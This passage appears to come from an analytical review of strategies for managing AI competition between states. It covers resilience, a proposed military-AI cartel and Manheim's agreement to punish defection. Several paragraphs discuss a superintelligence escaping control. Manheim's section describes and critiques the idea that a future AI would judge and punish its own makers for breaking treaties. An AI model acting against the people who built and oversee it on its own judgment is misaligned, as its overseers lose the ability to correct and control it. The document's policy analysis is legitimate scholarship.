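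Both strategies therefore work well against a large but limited advantage, but much less well against a true strategic monopoly, which by definition overcomes the forces that were supposed to survive. Mazarr replies that such a monopoly is unlikely, partly because slow work such as validating discoveries and manufacturing goods will hold AI back. Fearon's analysis of nuclear weapons supports him. Neither argument covers a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control, since retaliation would not deter it and its makers would be among the victims. Mazarr's preparations would help more with smaller accidents, which he expects to come first.

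Resilience could also alarm the rival it is meant to calm. The review suggests that Beijing might see the hardening of American infrastructure as preparation for a breakout. Mueller thinks few such measures raise this concern, because most add little power to attack anyone. He seems right about power grids and hospitals. Datacentres are a harder case, because a rival that fears the AI inside them may be relying on being able to destroy them. Mueller acknowledges that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

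A government that adopts either strategy might still strike if it became desperate enough. It would then have a red line that it had never announced and perhaps never thought through. A formal promise not to preempt would make such a strike less likely, but it would also make any remaining red line more surprising.

### Vaynman and Volpe's cartel

States could instead agree on a line. Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel of leading states and companies would police only the distinction between military and civilian AI, because inspecting AI as a whole would expose too many secrets. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in military AI, run it on special hardware, develop it on isolated networks and require it to make decisions that people can understand. Regular audits would check compliance.

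Vaynman and Volpe cite the long-range rocket as a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while the launchers stayed above ground, so the two were easy to tell apart. The cartel would create such a difference deliberately.

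Companies might join for commercial reasons, since governments are large customers and could buy only from members. Exclusion can also be expensive. The American chemical industry stood to lose up to $600 million a year if it was left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The cartel would also press outsiders to follow its rules by making this a condition of access to advanced military AI, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear technology.

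Under this arrangement, auditors and the other members would decide whether a violation had occurred, so a frightened government would no longer be the only judge of its rival's conduct. But outsiders would have to follow rules they had no part in making. Another problem is that the cartel's line would separate military from civilian AI, and the most worrying project may be civilian. A company running a recursion to build better commercial software would have no reason to use a military watermark and could pass every audit.

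Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel would work only if the first state to reach AGI doesn't gain an advantage big enough to eliminate its adversaries, and if no member can keep a lead secret for long. Otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too strong for anyone to agree in the first place. So the cartel, like resilience, is most practical where a strategic monopoly is unlikely.

### Manheim's agreement to punish defection

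Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, tries to deal with the temptation directly by proposing a public agreement that anyone who breaks a broadly endorsed norm or treaty on AI should lose more than they gained by it. Unusually, the enforcer would be the AI that the violators built. Manheim expects that a superintelligence with roughly human values would understand treachery, and could refuse to reward its makers for breaking their word, or could punish them. If enough people endorsed the agreement in public, it would probably be in the AI's training data, and the AI's makers would struggle to hide it.

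A state considering a secret project would then have to worry that the AI it built would punish it. If the punishment were three times the gain, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the state thought there was more than a one in three chance that the AI would impose it. Detecting a project in time is the hardest part of deterrence by sabotage, but nobody would have to do so here, because the AI could learn afterwards what had happened.

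The judge would therefore be an AI that doesn't exist yet, and it would rule too late to prevent anything. The proposal depends on the AI being friendly and willing to act against its makers. Manheim accepts that a state might build one that obeys its makers and ignores everyone else's agreements, but thinks this would be self-defeating because such an AI would not be trustworthy. But a government seeking dominance might well think an AI that obeys only that government is the most trustworthy kind. An AI that escaped control entirely would have no particular reason to enforce a treaty.

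As Manheim acknowledges, the agreement contains no rules about AI development. Companies and countries would still have to decide what counts as defection. An AI asked to punish defection would have to determine, for example, whether a laboratory that automated 95% of its research had defected.
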